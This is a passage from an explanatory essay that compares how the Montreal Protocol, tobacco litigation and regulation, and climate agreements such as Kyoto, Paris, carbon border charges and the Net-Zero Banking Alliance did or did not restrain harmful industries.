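The ability to detect future violations is at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the World Meteorological Organization warned that the capacity to track long-term recovery is disappearing. In Kigali in November 2026, treaty members discussed new monitoring stations, particularly for the Global South, but according to the Ozone Secretariat they could not agree on how host countries would operate them. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured levels in the atmosphere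 do not match what countries report. Their decision only encouraged members to share measurements voluntarily and asked scientists for more analysis.

### The substitutes become the next problem

Many companies replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). HFCs contain no chlorine, so they do not harm the ozone layer, but they can warm the climate thousands of times more than the same weight of carbon dioxide. By 2016 their use was growing 10% to 15% a year. That October, members of the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, which requires them to cut HFCs by 80% to 85% over the following decades.

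Chatham House, a British policy institute, uses the Kigali Amendment to argue for drafting agreements before a crisis. A complete American-led draft was ready years before governments were willing to accept it, so they already had a text to work from when the politics changed. They still had to bargain, and the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026) recounts seven years of detailed negotiations that ended after an all-night session.

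The final agreement gave countries different schedules. Rich countries began their cuts in 2019. Most developing countries had to freeze their use in 2024, while a second group, including India and several hot Gulf states, faces no limit until 2028. The Ozone Secretariat notes that the amendment relies on the Protocol's existing fund and compliance system, so members did not have to build new institutions. The fund has approved $174.5 million for the first stage of HFC plans in 91 countries.

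By October 2026, 175 of the Protocol's 198 members had ratified the amendment, and almost all had met their first targets. World production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024, well before the amendment's own ban on trade with non-members begins in 2033. The early ratifications suggest that a trusted fund and available substitutes can attract members before any penalty applies, though governments may have joined because they expected the ban. Some chemical companies again had a commercial reason to agree, since Honeywell and DuPont had developed the next generation of refrigerants.

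### Is the ozone layer recovering?

Annual measurements of the ozone hole can be misleading because its size depends heavily on the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in recent decades, according to WMO (2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, and NOAA attributes its size to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had remained at the peak level they reached around the year 2000. NOAA's scientists still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

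If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the 2022 scientific assessment, as summarised in WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

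The ozone layer may recover later than those dates. The Protocol exempts chemicals that factories use up in making other products, on the assumption that only about 0.5% would escape. *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) concludes that emissions from this exempt use are slowing the recovery. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports research suggesting that these emissions and debris from spacecraft could together delay recovery by up to a decade. Companies can therefore obey the treaty and still do more damage than its drafters expected. Members could tighten the exemption, which would again impose costs on particular industries.

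### Conditions the treaty found and conditions it made

Before the treaty, a small number of companies and large economies already dominated the CFC market, and the UN Environment Programme was already acting as convener. The evidence was widely accepted but incomplete, and became much stronger within months of the signing. Spray cans had an affordable substitute, but for most other uses substitutes arrived only after the treaty had guaranteed a market for them. The chemistry of CFCs made compliance partly visible from the start, and the treaty added national reports and, later, licences. The treaty also provided almost all of the penalty for refusing and the compensation for those who lost out, both of which the voluntary campaign of the 1970s had lacked.

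## Lawsuits and changing norms against a resisting industry: tobacco

The cigarette companies of the 1950s sold little besides cigarettes, so they had more to lose than DuPont did when it gave up CFCs. They were also few and rich, while the people they harmed were scattered, often addicted, and rarely able to prove what had made them ill. Scientists had strong evidence by 1950 that smoking caused lung cancer, but American states didn't win a national settlement from the companies until 1998, and a world treaty on tobacco came into force only in 2005. Tobacco still kills more than 8 million people a year (Gannon, Bach and colleagues, 2023, *Big tobacco's dirty tricks*).

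### How the companies organised first

*Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* traces the evidence back to 1939, when the surgeons Alton Ochsner and Michael DeBakey published a paper linking smoking to lung cancer. In 1950 larger American and British studies found that lung cancer patients were much more likely than other patients to have smoked heavily. By 1953 researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting their skin with cigarette tar.

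Each company was tempted to respond by advertising its own brand as the safe one. In 1953 the research director of one firm mused about what a "cancer-free cigarette" would let it do to the competition. But such an advertisement would have implied that ordinary cigarettes caused cancer. The companies therefore had a collective action problem of their own, since each might gain by being the first to compete on health, but all would do better if none did.

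On 15 December 1953, the heads of all but one of the major American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York (PBS, *A Council of War*). They hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton, whose founder, John Hill, had given up smoking for his health. *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* (Brandt, 2007) reports that Hill insisted the companies present a united front on science even while they competed for customers. He distrusted advertising because the public would see it as self-interested. Scientists were more credible, so his staff looked for any who doubted the link between smoking and cancer or had another explanation for the disease.

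Three weeks later the companies published "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers" in 448 newspapers. In the statement, which *TIRC Announced* reproduces, they denied that there was proof against cigarettes, called people's health a responsibility "paramount to every other consideration in our business", and announced a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to pay for studies. A Philip Morris vice-president promised that year that the company would "stop business tomorrow" if it knew its product was harmful. DuPont kept a similar promise about CFCs days after a decisive scientific report, but the cigarette companies avoided having to keep theirs by never accepting any report as decisive.

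Some of the tobacco companies' own scientists already thought smoking was linked to lung cancer. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that they tended to confirm the link. In 1958 a British American Tobacco scientist toured laboratories in North America, inside and outside the industry, and found that all but one of the people he met believed smoking caused lung cancer. Meanwhile the industry's research committee mostly paid for work on other subjects. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their research had anything to do with smoking and health.

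A 1972 memo from the Tobacco Institute, the companies' lobbying group, described the strategy as creating doubt about the health charge "without actually denying it", as SourceWatch quotes it. Doubt was enough because the companies were defending an existing habit. Smokers needed only a reason to put off quitting, and politicians needed only a reason to wait. The companies also sold filtered and low-tar cigarettes to people worried about cancer. These seemed safer, but smokers could cancel any benefit by inhaling the milder smoke more deeply.

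Olson and Wilson would both have expected a few firms with everything at stake to out-organise millions of smokers and non-smokers. The companies added to this advantage by recruiting allies. *Hiding in the Shadows* describes how Philip Morris used polls to work out which other industries it could best draw into its fight against a Massachusetts rule on disclosing ingredients. In Britain the companies offered governments voluntary marketing codes. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document as evidence that the companies knew the codes didn't work and promoted them to prevent binding rules.

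### From a private habit to harm to others

In January 1964 the US Surgeon General, Luther Terry, published a report by ten experts who had reviewed the evidence for more than a year. The 387-page report called cigarettes a major cause of lung cancer and chronic bronchitis, according to a *LIFE* article reproduced in the Center for the Study of Tobacco and Society's *Blowing Smoke*. Congress then required a warning on every packet and later banned cigarette advertisements on television and radio. The warnings also helped the companies, which could now tell juries that smokers had known the risk.

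Campaigners made faster progress when they shifted their focus to nonsmokers. The National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 3*, from the early 1990s, describes this shift. In 1977 Berkeley, California, passed the first modern local law limiting smoking in restaurants and other public places. Scientists then had no direct evidence that ordinary exposure to other people's smoke caused chronic disease in adults, so the early laws rested largely on discomfort and suspicion of harm.

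The industry understood the threat from the non-smokers' movement before most health organisations did. In 1978 a secret poll for the Tobacco Institute found that people thought a smoker's own health was the smoker's business, but harm to others was not. The pollsters called the movement "the most dangerous development to the viability of the tobacco industry" so far.

Evidence to support the campaign came after it had begun. By 1982, three studies had looked at non-smoking women whose husbands smoked, and all three found a raised risk of lung cancer. By 1986 there were 13 studies on second-hand smoke and lung cancer, and Surgeon General C. Everett Koop concluded that year that second-hand smoke caused lung cancer and other diseases. By 1992 the Environmental Protection Agency had 30 studies from eight countries, and 24 of the studies showed a higher risk. Second-hand smoke added far less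 risk for each person than smoking did, but the people exposed to it had not chosen that risk.

Local smoking laws became more common and stricter. By 1992, 543 cities and counties had them, covering about 67 million people. In 1984 no local law had completely banned smoking in restaurants or workplaces, but by September 1992, 42 did so in one or both.

Campaigners chose city councils because the companies were weaker there. Glantz and Samuel (1991) report in *Tobacco Control Activities and the Tobacco Industry's Response in California Communities* that the industry's usual tactics failed locally and that the outcome depended mainly on whether health groups made a serious effort. This fits Oliver's point that a campaign needs only a few committed people. Americans for Nonsmokers' Rights (2018), a campaign group, adds that local laws are easier to enforce and that states are more likely to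 act once many of their residents live under one.

The companies responded by asking state legislatures to stop local governments from adopting new smoking rules, and by 1992 seven states had done so. The companies also warned that restaurants would lose customers, but researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, examined sales in four Californian cities with complete bans and found no loss. Each town that tried a ban made that warning harder to believe in the next one. The bans also needed few inspectors, because anyone in the room could see a lit cigarette.

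### Documents that changed the lawsuits

Smokers began suing tobacco companies in 1954. Over four decades they brought more than 800 claims and won only two verdicts, both of which appeal courts overturned. The companies refused to settle, outspent each opponent, and argued that smokers had chosen to smoke.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Within weeks newspapers were publishing documents that Merrell Williams, a paralegal, had secretly copied at a law firm working for the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson. In one, from 1963, the company's general counsel wrote that nicotine was addictive. Someone also anonymously sent copies to Stanton Glantz, a tobacco researcher in San Francisco, who published the first research on them with his colleagues in 1995.

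In May 1994 Mississippi's attorney general sued the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. The suit turned a loss spread over a whole population into one large claim. If smoking costs a state $200 million a year and the state has 4 million taxpayers, each loses $50 a year. Nobody would go to court to recover that, but the state can sue for the full amount. Private lawyers covered much of the expense of the suit and would be paid only if they won.

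States also made better plaintiffs than smokers because the companies couldn't blame them for choosing to smoke. *A Complex Achievement* credits the litigation with shifting the legal argument from smokers' responsibility to the companies'. The leaked documents supported the new argument by helping the states allege that the companies had hidden what they knew.

*Tobacco* (Hering 2018), a chapter written for the states' association of attorneys general, describes the state lawsuits that followed. Minnesota and its largest private insurer sued the tobacco companies in August 1994, accusing them of conspiring to suppress research and keep safer cigarettes off the market. By the summer of 1997, 40 states had sued. Each new case increased the companies' potential losses, and later states could reuse the arguments and documents from earlier cases. Liggett, the smallest of the major companies,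 also broke with the rest of the industry by settling with some states, admitting that smoking caused cancer, and agreeing to hand over documents.

In June 1997 the states and the other companies agreed to a deal worth $368 billion over 25 years. It would have banned class actions against the companies and capped their annual payments to individuals, so it needed an act of Congress. Legislators raised the price to $516 billion and removed the legal protection, and the bill failed. The two sides then negotiated a narrower settlement that did not need congressional approval.

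### The Master Settlement Agreement

Forty-six states and the four largest cigarette companies signed the Master Settlement Agreement in November 1998. The other four states had already settled separately. The companies agreed to make annual payments indefinitely, which negotiators expected to total about $206 billion over the first 25 years. In return, the states gave up their claims for the cost of treating smokers, though individual smokers could still sue.

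The companies also gave up billboards, cartoon characters, payments for showing cigarettes in films, and any marketing aimed at young people. They closed the Tobacco Institute and the successor to the 1954 research committee, agreed not to oppose certain laws against youth smoking, and put the documents from the lawsuits on public websites.

Firms that had not signed could have wrecked the agreement. Richard Daynard, a law professor, told the American Museum of Tort Law that the signatories had to raise prices to pay for it. A firm that had not signed had no payments to make, so it could sell more cheaply and take their customers. Two linked provisions dealt with this.

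The first was a model law that the states were encouraged to pass. According to NAAG's *Enforcing State Tobacco Laws*, for every cigarette it sold, a company that stayed out had to put nearly as much money into a locked account as it would have paid as a member. The company got the money back after 25 years unless a state won a claim against it.

The second provision gave states a strong reason to enforce that law. If the signatory companies lost market share, and independent economists found that the agreement was a significant cause, the companies' payment to the states could fall by three times the percentage lost. A 4% loss under the agreement's formula would cut the payment by 12%. States that had diligently enforced the law were exempt, and their part of the cut fell on the states that had not, which could lose their whole payment for the year.

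The drafters left a costly gap in the deposit rule. A company outside the settlement could reclaim any part of its deposit that exceeded the state's share of what the company would have paid nationally as a member. Missouri's share was about 2%, so a company that sold only in Missouri could get back almost 98% of its deposit. All but one of the states later closed the gap, and they also began to keep lists of approved brands and seize any brand not listed.

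Like the ozone treaty's trade rules, these provisions made joining more attractive, and more than 40 smaller companies did join. They also shielded the largest firms from cheap competitors. Outsiders argued in court that this broke competition law, but by 2018 they had lost every decided case.

A more lasting criticism is that the settlement gave states a financial stake in cigarette sales. Heidi Heitkamp, who had negotiated for North Dakota as its attorney general, told the North Dakota Legislature in 1999 that payments would fall as cigarette shipments fell and would reach zero if Americans stopped buying cigarettes. Many states borrowed against the future income. In 2003, when an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal a verdict, attorneys general from more than 30 states supported a smaller bond because they feared a bankruptcy would interrupt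 the settlement payments.

The states could also spend the money as they liked, and they used only a fraction of it to reduce smoking. Although they depended on the money, they still took R. J. Reynolds to court over advertisements in magazines with many teenage readers, and in 2006 they got it to restrict its marketing of sweet-flavoured cigarettes.

That same year a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, found the companies guilty of racketeering in a 1,653-page ruling. She imposed only minor sanctions because an appeals court had limited her powers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*. Although the ruling was the most severe judgment of the companies' conduct, it cost them far less than their 1998 settlement.

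### A treaty that keeps the industry out

The World Health Organization's members adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it took effect in February 2005 after 40 countries had ratified it. More than 180 have now joined. The United States signed but never ratified it, and Indonesia, one of the largest cigarette markets, did not sign. Countries that join agree to use taxes to reduce smoking, protect people from smoke indoors, put large warnings on packets, and ban advertising as far as their constitutions allow.

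Free-riding is a smaller problem with tobacco than it was with ozone. A country that cuts smoking keeps most of the benefit whatever its neighbours do, so the convention didn't need trade sanctions to make joining worthwhile. Governments lacked the political strength to act at home. The convention gave health ministries a commitment to cite, and it gave governments such as Uruguay's a legal defence. Smuggling does cross borders, and members wrote a separate protocol on it.

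Article 5.3 of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control requires members to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Guidelines from 2008 advise governments to meet the companies only when necessary, to do so openly, and to refuse partnerships and voluntary codes. The ozone treaty's members, by contrast, put industry engineers on their expert panels. The difference is reasonable because chemical companies could profit from replacing CFCs, while cigarette companies had used research committees and voluntary codes to prevent change.

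Researchers disagree about how much the convention achieved. In a 2017 comparison of 126 countries, Shannon Gravely and colleagues found that smoking fell further where governments had fully adopted more of the convention's main measures. Steven Hoffman and colleagues reported in 2019 that world cigarette consumption had not fallen any faster after 2003 than before. Consumption fell faster than expected in rich countries but rose above the expected level in poorer ones. Both findings can be right if the measures work but many governments would have made the same choices about them without a treaty.

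### Why fewer people smoke

US government surveys show a long decline in adult smoking:

| Year | Adults who smoked |
|---|---|
| 1965 | 42% |
| 1980 | 33% |
| 1990 | 25% |
| 1998 | 24% |
| 2010 | 19% |
| 2022 | 12% |

About 60% of the fall came before the settlement, so lawsuits cannot explain most of it. But progress had almost stopped in the 1990s, and teenage smoking was rising. NAAG's *The Master Settlement Agreement* reports that regular smoking among high-school students fell from 36.4% in 1997 to 6.0% in 2019, and that total cigarette consumption more than halved over roughly the same period. The association represents the officials who negotiated the settlement, and its figures leave out vaping, which more than a quarter of high-school students had taken up by 2019.

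Raising prices is the best-documented way to reduce smoking. The World Bank estimated in 1999 that a 10% price rise cuts demand by about 4% in rich countries and 8% in poorer ones. The settlement probably worked partly in this way, since smokers paid for most of it through higher cigarette prices.

In a 2002 review of 26 studies, Caroline Fichtenberg and Stanton Glantz found that smoke-free workplaces reduced the share of employees who smoked by 3.8 percentage points, and that those who continued smoked about three fewer cigarettes a day. The effect of norms is harder to isolate, because laws and attitudes influence each other. Benjamin Alamar and Glantz estimated in 2006 that if all Americans disapproved of smoking as much as Californians did, consumption would fall by 15%, the same drop as from a tax of $1.17 a packet. That figure is best treated as a rough guide, because states with stronger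 disapproval may differ in other ways and Glantz also campaigned against smoking.

### Canada's settlement and the sales bans

Lawsuits against tobacco companies are still producing large settlements. In 2015 a Quebec court awarded about C$15 billion to some 100,000 smokers and former smokers. When the companies lost their appeal in 2019, their Canadian subsidiaries sought bankruptcy protection, according to Insurance Journal's *Canada Court Approves $23 Billion Settlement to End Big Tobacco Lawsuits* (2025). This brought all the claimants, including provinces that had filed their own suits, into one negotiation. In March 2025 an Ontario court approved a settlement of C$32.5 billion.

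*Health groups highlight gaps in $32.5 billion settlement agreement with tobacco companies* (So, 2025) reports that governments will receive C$24.7 billion of the settlement and individuals C$7.7 billion. The health groups want provinces to make up for the agreement's gaps by strengthening tobacco control themselves. Much of the money will come from the companies' future profits, so Canadian governments now have the same awkward financial interest in cigarette sales as American states.

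Some governments want to phase out tobacco sales by birth date. From 1 January 2027, British shops may not ever sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, according to the NHS's *What is the new law on tobacco*. The Maldives introduced a similar ban in November 2025, and Génération sans tabac, a French campaign group, reports that a committee of the National Assembly has voted for one. New Zealand passed a similar ban in 2022, but a new government repealed it before it took effect and counted on the tobacco revenue to help pay for tax cuts.

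A generational ban avoids much of the usual resistance because it takes nothing from adults who already smoke and tobacco companies lose customers only gradually. The companies still oppose it, and an Imperial Tobacco Canada executive said it would expand the black market, according to The Canadian Press' *Behind the push to make smoking and vaping illegal for a generation* (2026). British campaigners say the industry exaggerates this risk, and the British government says illicit cigarette consumption fell by 25% after it raised the smoking age from 16 to 18. Bentley (2026), in *A new generation of the same old nicotine policy mistakes*, objects on principle that the bans restrict adults' freedom and that their supporters ignore the record of prohibition. Canada's government is not currently considering a generational ban.

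Britain left vapes legal for adults, partly because smokers use them to quit. Trials suggest that 8 to 11 in 100 people who try to quit with nicotine vapes succeed, compared with about 6 in 100 who use patches or gum. Vapes are less harmful than cigarettes, but nobody yet knows their long-term effects. Canada's Lung Health Foundation, which wants a ban to cover vapes, points out that children who vape are 3.5 times more likely to smoke later. These children might have been more likely to smoke anyway, so the figure does not prove that vaping leads to smoking.

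### Half a century between evidence and restraint

The Montreal Protocol came 13 years after the first warning about CFCs, while the Master Settlement Agreement on cigarettes came 48 years after the studies of 1950. Addiction and the decades between starting to smoke and falling ill explain part of the difference. Tobacco companies also prolonged the delay by disputing the evidence long after independent scientists had accepted it. Philip Morris did not publicly acknowledge the medical consensus until October 1999.

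Few of the seven conditions helped restrain the tobacco industry at the start. Having few pivotal actors helped the industry instead, because a handful of companies could agree on a strategy in one hotel meeting. The companies also had a convener first, while their opponents had none until the states' attorneys general took on that role in the 1990s. The companies kept the evidence in dispute, and a substitute that many smokers would accept arrived only after most of the decline in smoking. Smoke-free rules made compliance visible, lawsuits provided a penalty, and the settlement extended that penalty to firms that refused to join. Compensation went mainly to governments and gave them a reason to want the industry to survive.

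## Pledges and alliances when restraint is costly: climate

A country that gives up coal pays the whole cost but shares most of the climate benefit with everyone else, whereas a town that banned smoking in its restaurants kept the cleaner air for its own residents. Governments have tried to solve this problem since they signed the first UN climate treaty in 1992, first with binding targets for rich countries and then with voluntary pledges by all countries. A large group of banks also made pledges. Greenhouse gas emissions still came to the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), an account of the latest annual report from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP).

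### Why fossil fuels are harder to give up than CFCs

DuPont earned only about 2% of its revenue from CFCs, but coal, oil and gas supply roughly four fifths of the world's energy. Cutting emissions therefore means replacing power stations, cars, boilers and steelworks that can run for decades. China, the United States, India and the European Union produce about half of all emissions, so a few governments matter a great deal, but each would have to change what millions of companies and households do. Some other governments depend on income from selling fossil fuels.

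The costs of cutting emissions also come long before most of the benefits. Carbon dioxide warms the planet for centuries, so people who pay for emissions cuts today mostly help people who are not yet born. In *Climate Clubs*, Nordhaus (2015) calls this temporal free-riding because the present generation enjoys cheap energy and leaves the damage to later generations.

Nordhaus also calculated how little countries would do out of self-interest. In the simplest version of the model, a country with a tenth of the world's output suffers a tenth of the damage. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $25 of harm worldwide, that country loses $2.50 from each tonne it emits, so it won't spend more than $2.50 to avoid emitting one. Ten such countries acting separately would each do a tenth of what would be best for them jointly. With the actual sizes of the world's economies, the figure is about 12%.

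The United States expected to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country cut them. Cutting greenhouse gases looked much less worthwhile. Sunstein cites estimates, which Nordhaus helped produce, that the Kyoto climate treaty would cost the country $325 billion and bring it $12 billion in benefits. Many later estimates of the damage from climate change are several times higher, which would narrow the gap.

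Leakage of production to other countries is a danger here too, and Bourany (2024) notes that it strengthens the temptation to free-ride.

### What Kyoto left out

In 1997 governments adopted the Kyoto Protocol, which required industrialised countries to cut emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels between 2008 and 2012. The negotiators had the ozone treaty as a model but left out most of the provisions that had left countries worse off if they refused to join.

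| Provision | Ozone treaty | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who had to make cuts | All members, with ten extra years for developing countries | Industrialised countries only |
| Trade with non-members | Restricted | Unrestricted |
| Needed to take effect | 11 ratifications, covering two thirds of world consumption | 55 ratifications, including countries with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 carbon dioxide |
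| Penalty for a member that broke the rules | Possible loss of trade rights and funding | A larger cut in the next period |

The Kyoto Protocol's first problem was participation. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any treaty that spared developing countries from limits, and in 2001 President George W. Bush rejected the Protocol. The United States had produced about 36% of the emissions that counted towards the 55% threshold for the treaty to take effect. The threshold was meant to reassure early joiners, but without the United States it couldn't be met unless Russia, which had produced another 17%, joined. Russia was reluctant and waited until late 2004, by which time the EU had agreed to support its bid to join the World Trade Organization.

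The Kyoto Protocol's penalty for missing a target was easy to avoid. A country that fell short had to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus 30%, but it could refuse a target for that period or leave the treaty. Canada, whose emissions were far above its limit, announced its withdrawal in December 2011. Its environment minister said that staying would have meant spending C$14 billion on other countries' emission credits. Japan and Russia remained members but declined new targets.

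All 36 countries that took part fully in the Kyoto Protocol's first commitment period complied, although nine of them had to buy credits to do so. This fits Barrett's view that getting countries to join is harder than getting them to comply. It also fits the warning from Downs and colleagues that compliance can be high because a treaty requires little change, since the former communist countries' emissions had collapsed along with their industries before the protocol existed.

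### Pledges that countries write for themselves

The Paris Agreement of 2015 solved the participation problem by requiring much less of governments. They agreed to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. Each country must write and submit its own plan, called a nationally determined contribution, and is supposed to submit a stronger one every five years. Countries report their emissions and review their collective progress, but they have no legal duty to achieve their plans, and nobody can penalise them for falling short.

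Almost every country joined the Paris Agreement, but many have been late to submit the plans it requires. New plans were due in early 2025. By September, only 60 countries, with 63% of global emissions, had submitted or announced targets for 2035, according to the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian.

In Foreign Affairs' *How to Fix Failing Global Climate Accords* (2020), Nordhaus argued that Paris repeated Kyoto's mistake, because voluntary arrangements invite free-riding. The political scientist Thomas Hale thinks this misdiagnoses the problem. According to Hale (2020), in *Catalytic Cooperation*, the main obstacle is that many actors have too little reason to start. Three features of climate policy can change that:

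- Cutting emissions often brings private benefits too, such as cleaner city air.
- Countries want different things, so some will act while others hold back.
- Action becomes cheaper or politically easier as more actors take part.

*Catalytic cooperation* (Hale 2018), an earlier version of the theory, describes how a critical mass of first movers can change the costs and benefits for everyone who acts later. An agreement like Paris doesn't need to make promises binding if it can keep countries returning with new plans until more of them want to act.

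The disagreement is largely about whether costs stay fixed. Nordhaus's model covers a single period, so one country's spending on clean energy can't make it cheaper for the next country. In the ten-actor model, a lone actor gained from restraint only once the cost fell below its own benefit. Hale argues that early movers can lower the cost that far. Doing so weakens the dilemma itself, whereas the committed minorities in threshold models change only what others expect.

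### Who made solar panels cheap?

Solar panels and lithium-ion batteries are the best evidence for Hale's argument. The price of each fell by about 90% during the 2010s. Panel prices have tended to drop by about a fifth each time the total number ever made doubled, so early buyers made panels cheaper for later ones.

Governments paid for much of that early demand. Japan began subsidising rooftop panels in 1994, and a German law of 2000 guaranteed owners a high price for their solar electricity for 20 years. Chinese companies used cheap credit and other state help to build factories to supply this market. When European countries cut their subsidies, China expanded its own market. Goksin Kavlak, James McNerney and Jessika Trancik estimated in 2018 that policies stimulating demand accounted for about 60% of the fall in panel prices between 1980 and 2012.

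Climate policy contributed less to the development of batteries. Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for camcorders, and makers of phones and laptops funded years of improvements. Subsidies for electric cars, especially in China, then created a much larger market.

Little of this was deliberate international coordination. Germany didn't make its payments conditional on what other countries did, and China wanted an export industry and less dependence on imported oil. The United States and the EU even put duties on Chinese panels in the early 2010s. Treaties probably helped a little, since Kyoto gave European governments a reason to subsidise clean energy. UNEP's 2025 report credited Paris with a "pivotal" role in lowering forecasts of warming and spreading renewable technology, as Carbon Brief noted. But panel prices had already fallen steeply by 2015, when Paris was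 adopted, and this may have made the agreement easier to sign. The evidence is stronger for Hale's claim that early movers can lower costs for others than for the claim that Paris caused them to act.

Cheap substitutes also don't guarantee restraint. A country whose demand for electricity is growing can build solar farms and keep burning coal.

### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

Nordhaus instead proposed a "climate club" that would penalize countries for staying out. Members would each set a carbon price at or above an agreed minimum and charge a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members.

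In one example from the model, the United States decides whether to join a club of other rich countries with a carbon price of $25 a tonne. Without a tariff, it gains $7.0 billion a year by staying out and loses $1.2 billion by joining. With a 4% tariff, it loses $8.6 billion by staying out and gains $35.5 billion by joining.

Nordhaus divided the world into 15 regions and tested tariffs from zero to 10%. No region joined without a tariff, whatever the carbon price. Small tariffs were enough for modest prices but failed at the highest one:

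| Carbon price per tonne | Cut in emissions if all join | Tariff that secures all or nearly all of the possible gains |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 | 9% | 3% |
| $25 | 18% | 3% |
| $50 | 36% | 5% |
| $100 | 72% | None up to 10% |

At $100, most regions would rather pay the tariff than make the cuts. Few then join, so the tariff covers little of an outsider's trade, which weakens the penalty further.

These results rest on the generous assumption that outsiders don't retaliate. Most of the American gain from joining in the example comes from taxing the remaining outsiders' goods, and governments seldom accept that without retaliating. Nordhaus wanted to change trade law to forbid retaliation, which would need a separate agreement. The Niskanen Center's *Potential challenges to a climate club* adds that tariffs raise prices for consumers in the countries that impose them. Barrett and Dannenberg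 (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, conclude that linking trade to climate creates, at best, a coordination game, so the club would still need enough members to get started.

The model also leaves out payments between countries, because Nordhaus feared they would make a club unstable. Suppose three countries share a gain of 300 equally and any two can change the terms. Two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80, but another pair can then overturn that deal. The ozone fund avoided such bargaining by covering a defined set of costs, but the sums needed for climate are far larger.

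No government has adopted Nordhaus's tariff. The EU's carbon border adjustment mechanism is a different kind of charge on imports, based on the emissions from making each product. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, and is meant to protect European producers, who pay for their emissions, from competitors who don't. Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to bring countries into an agreement, because most emissions come from things that never cross a border. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates.

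Importers have owed the EU's carbon border charge on goods imported since 1 January 2026, but none has paid it yet. The price for the first quarter was €75.36 per tonne of carbon dioxide, according to Balkan Green Energy News (2026). *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable* (Silva, 2026) reports that the EU will start selling the certificates on 1 February 2027. Importers have until 30 September 2027 to hand them over, and the penalty for missing that deadline is €100 a tonne, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

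Some governments have begun to adapt anyway. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad from the EU's border charge, so a foreign government that charges its own factories keeps money that would otherwise go to the EU. The November rules on these deductions explicitly recognise Turkey's emissions trading system (Louis Haas, 2026, *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*). Britain will start its own border charge on 1 January 2027 and plans to exempt goods from the EU (Salvador, 2026, *UK carbon border plans put proof of origin on importers’ January checklist*). If the EU exempted British goods in return, the two would have something close to a small club.

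China has less reason to change. In *A guide to the EU CBAM*, written for the climate think tank Sandbag, Neder (2026) estimates that the charge would cost Chinese exporters €1.4 billion a year once it is fully phased in by 2034, if their goods had average carbon intensity. But China's covered exports are only 0.8% of its flat steel output. If China sent its cleanest products to Europe, which it could do without cutting its total emissions, its exporters could make a net gain of €147 million because European prices would also rise.

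On 1 December 2026 EU negotiators provisionally agreed to extend the EU's carbon border levy to 417 more products from 2028, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). They also agreed on a process for temporary exemptions if the levy seriously harms the EU's own market. This process may help the policy survive politically, but it gives exporters and importers something to lobby for.

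### How the banks' alliance came apart

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance, which banks launched in April 2021 with UN support, tried to restrain funding for fossil fuels. At its peak it had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). Members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending to net zero by 2050 and to align their financing with 1.5°C of warming. They also had to publish interim targets for polluting industries.

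Joining brought good publicity before that year's UN climate summit in Glasgow, and most of the sacrifice lay years ahead. But membership gave banks no exclusive business, and they could leave without penalty. A bank that refused a loan to an oil company might lose the customer to a rival.

American politicians then made membership riskier for banks. In October 2022, 19 state attorneys general demanded documents from the six largest US banks about their role in the alliance. Republicans in Congress argued that such groups were a "climate cartel" whose members were illegally agreeing to deny finance to fossil fuel companies. The banks had to weigh possible lawsuits and lost state business against the goodwill they got from a voluntary pledge.

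Donald Trump's election in November 2024 settled the matter for the American banks, and others followed:

| When | Main departures |
|---|---|
| December 2024 | Goldman Sachs, Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America |
| January 2025 | Morgan Stanley, JPMorgan Chase, Canada's six largest banks |
| February and March 2025 | Macquarie of Australia, several large Japanese banks |
| July and August 2025 | HSBC, Barclays, UBS |

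The alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its requirements. In April 2025 it dropped the requirement to align with 1.5°C and issued guidance that gave banks more flexibility, as Argus Media's *Members vote to wrap up net zero banking initiative* (2025) reports. In August it paused its activities and asked members to vote on replacing membership with published guidance. They agreed, and the alliance closed on 3 October 2025.

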